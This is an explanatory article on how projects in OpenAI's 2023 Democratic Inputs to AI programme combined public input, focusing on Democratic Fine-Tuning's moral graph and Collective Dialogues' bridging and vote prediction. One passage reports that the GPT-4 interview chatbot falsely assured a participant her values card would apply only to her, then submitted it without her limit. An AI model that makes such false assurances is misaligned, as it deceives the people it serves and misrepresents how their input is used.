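# How the projects in OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme aggregated public input

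## The grant programme and the problem of combining opinions

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. Through its non-profit arm, it paid ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for members of the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Developers can steer such a model with written guidance in the form of rules, descriptions of values, or example cases that have already been decided. Most of the ten teams tried to let several hundred people produce that guidance together. The difficulty was combining several hundred opinions into a text short enough to use.

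### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), came out on 25 May and named Polis among its inspirations. Polis is a website where people write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. In early May, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had sought the help of Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, at a meeting described in TIME journalist Billy Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024).

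Each team had to build a working prototype, run it with at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, fourteen weeks before the reports were due. Teams could take a question about model behaviour from OpenAI's list or write their own. Questions on the list included "How should AI assistants respond to questions about public figure viewpoints?" and "In which cases, if any, should AI assistants offer emotional support to individuals?" Another was whether a model's answers on subjects such as women's rights should vary by country or culture. Others dealt with medical and legal advice, how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, and whom an image generator should draw when asked for "a CEO". OpenAI encouraged teams to pick questions that needed more than a simple yes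 or no.

The call for proposals left open how to reach a decision. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. A footnote mentioned elected representatives, majority voting, randomly chosen citizens and "liquid democracy", in which voters can pass their vote to someone they trust. The review criteria included scale, results that someone could act on, a process that outsiders could understand, and influence for smaller groups on matters that concern them greatly. These criteria may conflict, since a simple majority vote, for example, is very easy to understand but does very little for small groups.

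The results were not binding, and OpenAI wrote that they were not meant to be, at least for now. It said the specific answers mattered less than advances in the process itself. In August 2025 OpenAI reported using input from over 1,000 people to update its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but the 2023 grants carried no such promise. Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX argued that a process without binding force is by definition not democratic, and called such exercises "market research". Moats and Ganguly (2024) report her remark in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, an independent review for which they read the teams' reports and heard from six of the ten teams. Harris has a point about the word "democratic", but binding force matters less for understanding how the rules work, because a voting rule produces the same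 winner from the same votes whether or not anyone acts on the result. People may, however, vote less carefully when the result has no effect.

### The ten teams

The programme received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to OpenAI's update on the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), far more than ten teams qualified, and a joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten to span different backgrounds and approaches. The variety of rules for combining opinions therefore partly reflects the committee's choices, and doesn't show which rules applicants in general preferred.

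OpenAI (2023) lists the projects alongside their code. Its descriptions, Moats and Ganguly's one-line summaries and, for the steps in Aligned, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Updates* give this picture:

| Project | What participants submitted | What the process selected | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Chat answers, which an LLM turned into short descriptions of values | Values that participants judged wiser in a given context | Ranking by judged wisdom |
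| Collective Dialogues | Written answers; votes on other people's answers | Widely supported answers, reworked into policy clauses | Bridging (support across differing groups) |
| Aligned | Guidelines for AI; ratings of other people's guidelines | Guidelines with support from people who usually differ | Bridging |
| Recursive Public | Short statements; agree or disagree votes | Points of high agreement, and disputed topics for a second round | Agreement thresholds and groups of similar voters |
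| Generative Social Choice | Free-text opinions | A set of five statements | Proportional representation |
| Inclusive.AI | Views in a discussion with a chatbot as moderator; voting tokens | Values for AI to put first | Token voting |
| Deliberation at Scale | Spoken contributions in small video calls | Principles that a small group settled on | Discussion |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler) | Views in online and in-person focus groups | Views that came out of the linked discussions | Discussion |
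| Case Law for AI Policy | Ratings of possible AI replies to a described situation; new variants of the situation | Decided cases | Judgment on cases; each community may choose the final procedure |
| Ubuntu-AI | Images and descriptions of their own artwork | Nothing by collective choice | None |

Ubuntu-AI's team mainly built a platform through which African artists and designers supply data about their work and are paid when AI developers use it. This may well address some people's complaints about AI better than any vote would, but the platform does not combine opinions, which leaves nine designs to compare.

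Moats and Ganguly see less variety among the projects than the table suggests. They describe almost all of them as variations on Polis, in which people submit statements and vote on them, and a mathematical method finds the consensus. This is often a fair description of how the projects collected opinions, though it fits Democratic Fine-Tuning and Case Law badly. But it understates the differences in the table's last column, since two teams can collect identical votes and still end up with different winners if they count the votes differently.

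In the transcript of a September 2023 demo day, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), one grantee sorts the teams by the part of the process they worked on: which cases to consider, who takes part, or how to aggregate input. Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme, had the teams fill in "process cards" listing the inputs and outputs of each process, partly to find where one team's component could replace another's.

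### From many opinions to one output

Even if AI could collect everyone's preferences, OpenAI would still have to combine a very long list of them, many of which contradict each other. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told TIME in November 2023 that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences", a remark that Perrigo published later. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, came closer to describing the difficulty in the company's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, when he spoke of having to "elicit, aggregate and incorporate" people's views.

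For example, a film club of ten neighbours might have five evenings to fill. The club asks what each member would enjoy. Collecting opinions, values or votes in this way is called elicitation. The members suggest thrillers, musicals and comedies. Each suggestion is a candidate item, meaning something the club could choose. Six members like thrillers and the other four like musicals, with no overlap. Three of the thriller fans and two of the musical fans would also enjoy a comedy.

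The club now knows everyone's preferences but still has no programme. It needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's inputs into one collective output.

Under majority voting, an item wins if more than half the members support it. Six of the club's ten members support thrillers, five support comedies and four support musicals. If the club votes separately each evening, it will watch five thrillers, and the four members who don't support thrillers will never see a film they like.

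Bridging ranks items by their support across groups that usually disagree. One simple method is to measure each item's support in both camps and use the lower figure as its score. Thrillers score zero because no musical fan wants one, and musicals score zero because no thriller fan wants one. Comedies score one half, so they win. Only five people enjoy a comedy, so bridging leaves one more member dissatisfied than majority voting did, but the dissatisfied members are no longer all in one camp.

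The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to other people's posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the system uses agreement among people with different perspectives as a signal that a note is accurate and neutral. That inference is sensible for factual corrections but much less reliable for values, because both sides may agree with a statement only because it commits them to nothing.

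Proportional representation gives each like-minded bloc a share of the places that matches its share of the people. With ten members and five evenings, every two members have a claim to one film. The simplest proportional programme is three thrillers and two musicals, which gives everyone something but drops the comedy that won under bridging. The rule depends on having several places to share out, which limits its use for AI. A set of five statements can portray a divided public quite well, but an assistant asked about vaccines must give one reply.

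All these counts give mild and strong preferences the same weight. If the four musical fans care a great deal and the thriller fans hardly care, the tally won't show the difference. To capture it, Inclusive.AI let people spread voting tokens over several statements.

### Where the options come from

Suppose nine of the ten neighbours would have loved a documentary about their own street, but nobody suggested one. It would have won under both majority voting and bridging if someone had, but it can't win under any rule because it never became a candidate item.

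Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has mostly avoided this problem by starting from a short, fixed list of options. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) illustrate the risk of this approach with the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate arrangements might have had much wider support, but they were not on the ballot.

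OpenAI's questions make this difficulty worse by design. "Should assistants offer emotional support?" has two candidate answers, but asking "in which cases, if any" allows as many as people can write down, because every exception or qualification makes a new one. Which answers are available to vote on therefore matters as much as the vote, and also affects how strong a fairness guarantee is. At the demo day, a member of the Generative Social Choice team explained that a promise not to ignore any large, united group is fairly weak if it covers only statements specified in advance. A group might unite around a statement that nobody has written yet, and the promise would not protect it.

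The projects differed in who wrote their items. Participants in the Recursive Public and Aligned wrote their own. Generative Social Choice used an LLM to compose statements from participants' opinions, and Collective Dialogues used one to draft policy clauses from the best-supported answers. In the Case Law project, experts named the features of a situation that might change the right reply, and participants used those features to create new cases. Under each arrangement, the wording depends partly on experts or an LLM, or more on some voters than on others.

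A second problem with a long list is that nobody can vote on all of it. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) report around 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes in each run of their process, with more than 1,500 participants. That is about twenty votes per response. Software estimates the missing votes from the ones people cast. Fish and colleagues go further and have an LLM predict how a participant would rate a statement they have never seen. In both designs, then, some of the support for a winning item is a forecast of what people would have said. The accuracy of these forecasts has to be tested, and it differs from team to team.

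### Agenda power

Agenda power is influence over an outcome that comes from choosing the questions, the candidate items or the rule, rather than from voting. In the film club, the person who collects suggestions has this power. If she finds comedies silly and leaves them off the list, every remaining film scores zero under bridging. Whoever decided that the neighbours would watch films, when some of them wanted to play cards, had even more agenda power.

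Some teams tried to give participants part of this power. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) call Polis a "wiki-survey", a poll that participants help to write, and they began with a round in which people named their own priorities for AI governance. The team still wrote the first statements and could remove harmful or off-topic ones, though it logged every moderation decision.

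OpenAI's share was larger. It confined the grants to questions about model behaviour, saying that it could test a changed model against an unchanged one, and acknowledged that this excluded economic impact, the distribution of AI's benefits and similar matters. A participant who mainly wanted the profits shared more widely therefore had little chance of seeing that view become guidance for a model, however many others agreed. One team also told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred principles (statements of what an AI should or should not do) to descriptions of problems or worries. Their review found that OpenAI did not try to steer the teams after funding them, so most of its influence probably came through the wording of the call and the choice of grantees.

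A value can therefore go missing at several points, and the final text won't show where. To find out, we can ask three questions of every design: what could participants submit, what could win under the rule, and what did the process filter out? In the film club, card games fell outside the question, the documentary never reached the list, and musicals were on the list but lost the majority vote. A different way of counting could have helped only the musical fans. Some filtering is necessary, since without it OpenAI would be left with the same collection of opinions it started with. But filtering can remove views that matter a great deal to the people who hold them. OpenAI reports that every Collective Dialogues session included a small group who thought it wrong, whatever the reason, to restrict an assistant from answering certain questions. They could express this view and others could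 vote on it, but majority voting produced outcomes that they strongly opposed.

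## Democratic Fine-Tuning: ranking values by which ones participants judge wiser

Majority voting counts only how many people support an item, so it left that small group with nothing. Under Democratic Fine-Tuning, participants compare values in pairs and judge which is wiser, so a value that few people submitted can still rank first. Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, designed the method. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the fullest account in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They did most of the work while Ryan Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the project.

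Democratic Fine-Tuning produces a moral graph, a network of short texts about values connected by arrows. An arrow from one value to another means participants judged the second wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. During a conversation, software would match the situation to a context in the graph and give the model the top-ranked value for that context.

### What counts as a value

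Klingefjord and colleagues begin by criticising vague principles. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used Polis to gather principles for a chatbot from the public. Participants agreed on statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can agree with these, but they hardly help a model choose between two replies.

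The paper therefore defines values more narrowly, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Being open is merely instrumental, since it matters only so that the dinner can happen there. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what the diner wants from the friendship.

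The team asks what a person pays attention to when choosing. Each such criterion is an "attentional policy", and it is "constitutive" if the person regards paying attention to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a one-sentence summary.

On this definition, one word can cover several values. Klingefjord's talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) gives three for honesty. One person pays attention to how a statement feels in the body, another to whether listeners might take the words to mean more than the speaker intended, and a third to whether the evidence is rigorous. Klingefjord told the audience they could ignore a card's title, which an LLM writes, and read the list.

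The format greatly changes how political positions are expressed. The paper pairs the rule "pro-choice" with criteria that participants gave, such as whether the assistant can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. It pairs "follow the word of the religious leader" with whether the assistant can help her find people with more life experience. These criteria are much easier to check a reply against than "freedom" or "tradition", and much easier for a political opponent to accept.

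### From an interview to a card

Each participant in the trial picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old who avoids homework to behave. In the third, a user asks for a description of the weapons that the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

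People usually answer such a question with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot asked follow-up questions, such as what good thing a rule protects, when the participant had lived by the value, or what someone they admire would notice in the same situation. Once it had a list of attentional policies, it checked that they mattered to the participant for their own sake and drafted a card, which the participant could correct. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants got as far as a card.

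Many of these cards overlapped, so software compared each new list with the cards already in the pool, and GPT-4 judged whether any of them expressed the same value. Under the strict written criteria, two cards match only if people following them would attend to exactly the same things, each author would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about, and both would attribute any remaining difference to an oversight. The cards must also be about equally detailed. When GPT-4 found a match, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted.

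Afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well, but the first person to express a value set the wording for everyone who later brought a similar one. By the end, roughly 485 people shared 85 cards, so merging had combined many of their opinions before anyone compared two values.

### Stories and votes

The project used short stories written by GPT-4 to find out which values people considered wiser. GPT-4 first grouped cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For a pair within a group, it noted what both values were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how each item on the first card would change. It then turned these notes into a first-person story about someone who moves from the first value to the second.

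Software showed each participant three stories close in theme to the participant's own card. Participants said whether the narrator of each had become wiser, or that they weren't sure. In one story from the parenting scenario, the narrator used to believe in discipline, stuck to routines and often felt "exhausted and uninspired". A conversation with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was the better route to personal growth.

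Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" by what a person no longer needs. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This may be because A clarifies what really mattered about B, or because A balances B with other important values. Switching to a value that concerns something else doesn't count, so participants judged neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

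Voters, however, judged whether a fictional person had become wiser by their own understanding of the word, which did not have to match this definition. The paper concedes that the stories make voters more likely to use the intended meaning but do not guarantee it.

An arrow enters the graph when a majority agrees that the second value in a pair is wiser than the first. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 trial report, describes a stricter test. The team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were spread too widely across "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure". Of 71 candidate pairs with enough votes, the team removed only two because of disagreement about direction. The published graph has 100 arrows, so the team presumably changed its threshold or added data between the two accounts.

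Each arrow is based on a small number of votes. Five hundred people judged three stories each, which makes 1,500 judgements, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The sample of 500 was representative, but the voters on each arrow were not, because the software matched stories to people by theme. This matching may improve the judgements if people know more about what they care about.

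### How PageRank finds the top value

The team then ranked the cards in each context with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. We can picture a walker who moves from card to card, usually following an arrow to a wiser card but sometimes jumping to a card at random. A card's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

Suppose there are four cards, W, X, Y and Z, and voters have agreed on arrows from W to Y, from X to Y and from Y to Z. All arrows have equal weight. The walker follows an arrow with probability 0.85, the usual "damping factor", and otherwise jumps to a random card. No arrow leaves Z, so from there the walker always jumps, which shares Z's score evenly among the four cards.

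Random jumps give every card the same base score, b. W and X have no incoming arrows, so each scores b. Y scores b plus 0.85 times the combined scores of W and X, which is 2.7b. Z scores b plus 0.85 times Y's score, which is 3.295b. The four scores must add up to 1, so 7.995b = 1 and b is about 0.125.

| Card | Incoming arrows | Score | Score without the arrow from Y to Z | Score after adding a fifth card, V |
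|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.111 |
| X | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.111 |
| Y | 2 | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.300 |
| Z | 1 (0 without the arrow from Y) | 0.412 | 0.175 | 0.366 |
| V | 0 | – | – | 0.111 |

Z beats Y, even though Z has one incoming arrow and Y has two, because Z's arrow comes from a card that others already point to. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 design post by the Meaning Alignment Institute, justifies this with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so it seems fair to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value as well. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of voting on candidates.

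The inference isn't always safe. Alice may trust Betty's view of Betty's own value but disagree with her about Carla's. The paper says transitivity seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research beyond that.

A single arrow can also change the ranking substantially. In the table, Z would have dropped from first place to joint last if voters had not agreed on the arrow from Y to Z. When an arrow rests on about 15 votes, a handful of people could cause such a drop by changing their minds.

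The fifth card, V, has no arrows because GPT-4 never wrote a story that led to it. It ties with W and X for the lowest score in the graph. Somebody suggested V, but participants had no chance to judge it wiser than another value, so its score would be the same even if all of them thought it the wisest. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover under 3% of them, though many of the pairs are unrelated. GPT-4 chose which pairs got a story, which gave it a lot of control over what participants could compare.

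### The case against voting, averaging and bridging

Klingefjord and colleagues reject three simpler ways of combining values: taking the values that get the most votes, turning values into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and averaging them, and using bridging, as Polis does.

The project's team objects to averaging values or voting on them, first because values depend on context. A single person in a city and a parent in a small town with a family of twelve may disagree only because they face different situations, and an average loses the information about which value suits which situation. This is a good reason not to pool answers from different contexts, but a weaker reason not to vote, since each context could have its own vote.

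The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that any method that looks for the typical or most widely shared view will miss insights that only a few people have had so far. People's values improve as they meet new situations and notice what they had missed, and the paper describes such methods as "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Bridging has the same problem because it picks what differing groups already accept. The paper adds that bridging tends to favour vague statements. For example, one principle from Anthropic's exercise was to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

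The moral graph does offer a way round this, since a value from three people can win, but only if others recognise it as better than their own. In a forum thread, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a commenter who broadly favoured the institute's approach asked what happens if people hold the wrong values and can't see it. Neither the graph nor any kind of vote protects against that.

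The moral graph is an aggregation rule in which majorities decide the arrows, although the paper uses the word "aggregative" only for the methods it rejects. It differs from them in what people vote on. The Meaning Alignment Institute described the trial's outcome as "a bridging result, but without any bridging math", and pointed to cases in which a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third wiser than either. These cases are encouraging, but the rule does not check any group's support separately. A group that makes up a twentieth of the sample would supply, on average, fewer than one of the 15 votes on an arrow, so it could unanimously object to a value without stopping it.

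### The trial with 500 Americans

The team recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for studies, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph contained 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, a loop of arrows in which no value came out as the wisest. The team ignored the arrows in this cycle when it ranked the values, although PageRank can run on a loop. In about 4% of cases, the team found a conflict that no third value could settle, and left the graph without a recommendation for those cases.

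Participants liked the process. In the survey, 89.1% felt it represented them well, 75.2% gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did and were more likely to trust the process to produce a wise ChatGPT. This is evidence that the chatbot didn't simply talk conservatives into liberal positions, or at least that they didn't feel it had. The institute also warned that people were judging a process without consequences, and that satisfaction would probably fall once a graph affected real models.

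The best-known result is that 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant their own value beside two others, one voted wiser and one voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's value was in a fair position. Later descriptions are broader. The paper's abstract reports that 89% thought "the final moral graph" was fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair. Participants who saw three cards could hardly have judged a graph of 85 values. Their approval still means something, because many of them accepted having their own value ranked below someone else's.

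For comparison, the team ran two studies on Polis, each with 300 people matched to the population in the same way. One repeated Anthropic's exercise, with a general request for chatbot rules and 25 of the original comments to start the discussion. The other used the abortion question and started with the first 25 chat responses from the team's own trial. The moral graph scored higher on every survey question that the team considered relevant to legitimacy.

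This is fair evidence that people prefer the whole experience but poor evidence for the aggregation rule, because the Polis participants also did not have a 15-minute conversation about what mattered to them. In the abortion study, they read other people's unedited opening remarks, while the moral graph's participants read polished cards. A better test would have given two groups the same interviews and cards, then ranked the cards by votes in one group and by which ones participants judged wiser in the other.

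Another check tested whether cards fit situations other than the one that produced them. Participants picked wise values for their scenario from a set that mixed cards from all three scenarios. They picked 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. The paper presents this as a sign that values generalise. It could equally mean that many of the cards were too general to relate closely to any scenario, which would be a problem for a method whose main advantage is supposed to be detail.

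### Does expertise rise to the top?

If the graph identifies the wisest values, those held by people with relevant experience should rise as more participants vote. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on the abortion scenario. An LLM found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and these contained 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations (about 13). As the team added arrows from more participants, this value rose to the top under PageRank. It slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

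The contrast between the two rankings is interesting because they use the same participants and the same card. But one card in one scenario is far too little to support the abstract's claim that the process "often" raises expert values. The people with experience gave 19 other values, and nearly four in five of their conversations produced one of those. If several of those values had fallen in the ranking, the same data would have shown the process lowering expert values. It would also help to know how often people without the experience gave "Informed Autonomy", since a card that is popular with everybody doesn't specifically reflect expertise. The card also could not have risen if GPT-4 had not written stories that led to it.

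Treating experience as expertise is also difficult here because people draw opposite lessons from experience. One participant, who would probably count among the 60, wrote that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. By the time of the study she firmly opposed abortion.

### What happened to "Don't do it"

Her interview, which the paper prints in full, shows how much the format can change. She began by writing that the girl should not have an abortion, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl "would be committing murder". An LLM rated her opening answer the most ideological of those to the abortion question.

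The chatbot asked a participant for a personal story, and she quoted the commandment against killing. It asked again, and she described a pregnancy scare in college. She wrote that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she had attended to in changing her mind, she mentioned how others would feel and how scared she had been, and a little later she added the guidance of the Bible. From these answers, the chatbot drafted a card titled "Religious Adherence" with the summary "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs."

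One participant approved her values card on the condition that the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users. When she still said no, it told her that the aim was to understand how ChatGPT should interact "with you specifically". She then answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and submitted a card without that limit. Both of its assurances were false, because the cards went into a common graph and the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture.

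The card also does not mention the fetus, whose death was her whole objection. Read literally, the card could even support the opposite of what she wanted, because helping a user follow her religious beliefs would give no reason to advise against abortion if her church permits it.

In the graph, her card joined a branch of religious values. The winner there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. This moves the guidance another step away from "Don't do it", because a user's conscience can permit something that a commandment forbids. Klingefjord and colleagues count the change as a success because each step made the guidance less ideological. They report that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winner over their own.

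### What survives the format

The chatbot is designed to replace slogans with the values behind them. For "My body, my choice", that might be that people have to live with their decisions. This is often an improvement, since a slogan gives a model little guidance on how to write a reply. The paper finds no correlation between how ideological people's opening answers were and how well they felt the values recorded for them represented them. But according to a footnote in the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial report, a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it. When it doesn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person, so the graph records an answer to a different question.

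Prohibitions fit values cards less well, because a card lists things to notice and "never do this" is not one of them. This applies to prohibitions from either side. The people in Collective Dialogues who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions would also have had to replace their rule with a value, perhaps one about trusting users with information. A model that weighs this value may still refuse to answer.

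A values card could in principle reflect claims about what we owe to others. The definition allows a card that lists what an unborn child might suffer, and a better interview might have produced one. But the format records only the concern, not the moral conclusion. The team's test for ideology also works against such claims, because it counts a strong moral judgement about other people's lives as a sign of an ideological answer. An American in 1850 who said that nobody should help to return an escaped slave would have been making such a judgement. Yet Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that a good model of values ought to recognise.

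Meaning Alignment Institute staff openly described the filtering in the August 2023 post. They wrote that the interview would trace "bad values" such as white supremacy to an underlying motive, such as protecting one's community. It would also remove collective goals, and they advised against using the method to decide which group should win at another's expense. They argued that most disputes have a solution everyone can accept once people stop arguing in slogans. They hoped that real conflicts over power would appear in the data as cycles of arrows, because each group would call its own value the wiser one.

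On this view, finding only one small cycle in a graph about abortion, parenting and a riot is encouraging, but cycles would be a poor warning of conflict if the interviews had already removed the group interests that cause them. A cycle also requires stories that connect values in a complete loop, and GPT-4 wrote stories only between values that it judged to be better and worse versions of each other. If it never paired "Religious Adherence" with "Informed Autonomy", for example, the two would sit in separate branches and the graph would show no conflict between them.

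Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the stories expose the method to model bias, and they leave the question of how far a convincing story can sway people to later work. The astronomy story suggests the effect may be quite large. Anyone could write the opposite story, about a person who chased one passion after another, finished nothing and then discovered discipline. Showing each version to half of the voters would be a simple way to measure the effect. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones about people whose values changed. This would help with credibility, but someone would still have to choose the stories.

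There is still a reasonable case for the outcome. A chatbot that told frightened girls they were contemplating murder would be intolerable to a large part of the public, and a chatbot can follow the advice to "consider her faith and her conscience". A majority vote would probably also have rejected the participant's view, but it would have put that view on the ballot and recorded how many people shared it, whereas in the moral graph it had disappeared before anyone else could vote on it.

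### Larger graphs and later models

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to go from three scenarios to 100, recruit participants worldwide and fine-tune (further train) a version of ChatGPT on the result. It estimated that recruiting people and running the software would cost $50,000. According to the March 2024 paper, a larger graph and a fine-tuned model were under way.

The larger graph is synthetic, with an LLM doing the moral reasoning in place of participants. *Research Applications*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of its projects, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for fine-tuning an open model as funded and in progress. In the same list, the institute seeks support for democratic uses of moral graphs, including a proposal on housing policy in San Francisco. In *Wise AI*, a grant application, Klingefjord wrote that a likely cause of failure was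 that a graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute followed up with *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1. It was trained on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, an LLM identified what was important to attend to and wrote a reply based on that. The model marks passages in its answers with the consideration behind them, so readers can see which value it was supposed to be following. It therefore uses the values-card format, but its training data did not draw on the votes of the 500 Americans.

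Since 2025 the institute has placed the moral graph in a wider programme called "full-stack alignment", which aims to align AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and regulators, with what people value. Edelman and colleagues argue that this requires "thick models of value", which include some account of what a value is and how values relate to one another. They contrast these with lists of preferences, which leave out people's reasons, and with free text, which allows slogans. Their main worked example for collective decisions is the moral graph. They say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and that whether the moral graph can scale to larger and more diverse populations is an open question.

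The Meaning Alignment Institute has more recently turned to writing about the character of models. In February 2026, its *Model Integrity and Character* compared Anthropic's new 84-page constitution for Claude, which describes the model's character in detail, favourably with the long list of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec at the time.

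## Collective Dialogues: selecting statements by their weakest group support

Collective Dialogues scores each statement by its support in whichever group likes it least, which lets some groups hold a statement back. In the moral graph, by contrast, a value could win even if everyone in a small group objected to it. Andrew Konya of Remesh, whose online platform the project used, designed and tested the process with Lisa Schirch and Colin Irwin, and Aviv Ovadya advised them on the design. They took the idea partly from peace negotiations, in which mediators start with points that both sides can already accept.

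In a collective dialogue, a moderator sends a few hundred people messages, polls and open questions. After each open question, participants type an answer, say whether they agree with some of the other participants' answers, and choose between pairs of them. In a live session, everyone does this at once, and each person then sees what share of the group agreed with their answer. The moderator can add questions during the session. People can also work through a dialogue in their own time, but then they don't see how the group responded.

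### The five stages

Konya and colleagues build a policy in five stages:

1. Between 250 and 300 people read background material on an issue, compare experiences and say how an AI assistant should behave.
2. Software finds the answers with the broadest support, and GPT-4 turns them into policy clauses. The facilitators, the team members who run the process, choose which clauses go into the first draft.
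3. Experts suggest corrections, and the facilitators revise the draft.
4. Another 250 to 300 people say what worries them about the draft and argue for and against it. The facilitators revise it again and collect the most widely accepted arguments in a "citizens' statement".
5. A further 1,000 people read the policy and the citizens' statement, then vote on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

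The bridging rule affects the policy only in the second stage. Anything the experts and facilitators add later goes to the final vote without having to meet the rule.

GPT-4 also compares every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the team's three trials, it flagged no conflicts but classified between 73% and 87% of the pairs as unrelated, so the test was not demanding.

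### Predicting the missing votes

The rule scores an answer using the share of each group that agrees with it. Each person votes on only a few answers, so the platform predicts the rest of their votes, a step the team calls elicitation inference. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and statements grow. The paper's prediction model, STUMP, combines a language model with a latent factor model, a type common in film and music recommendation.

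The language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers. STUMP compresses this list into a shorter one, and learns a list of the same length for each participant from the votes they have cast. To predict a vote, it multiplies the numbers in the same positions in the two lists, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

For example, if a participant's list is (2, −1) and an answer's list is (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the standard conversion turns into an 82% chance of agreement. For an answer with the list (−1, 1), the total is −3 and the chance is about 5%. Someone who has approved of answers that send users to official sources will probably get a predicted "agree" for a similar new answer.

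Black participants made up about 15% of the sample, so on average they cast only about three of the 20 or so votes on each answer, and the software had to estimate how the other Black participants would have voted. Errors in these estimates are more of a problem for the minimum than for total support. In a total, an overestimate for one group can offset an underestimate for another, but the minimum is the lowest estimate, which will often be for a group whose support the software has underestimated.

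In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) hid some of the votes from 14 public consultations, three of them run on Remesh, and tested how well several methods predicted them. Versions of STUMP best balanced predicting individual votes with preserving the overall pattern of opinion, but no method preserved that pattern faithfully. For each statement, the researchers also measured the error for the group whose approval a method predicted least accurately. Even the best method on this measure was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

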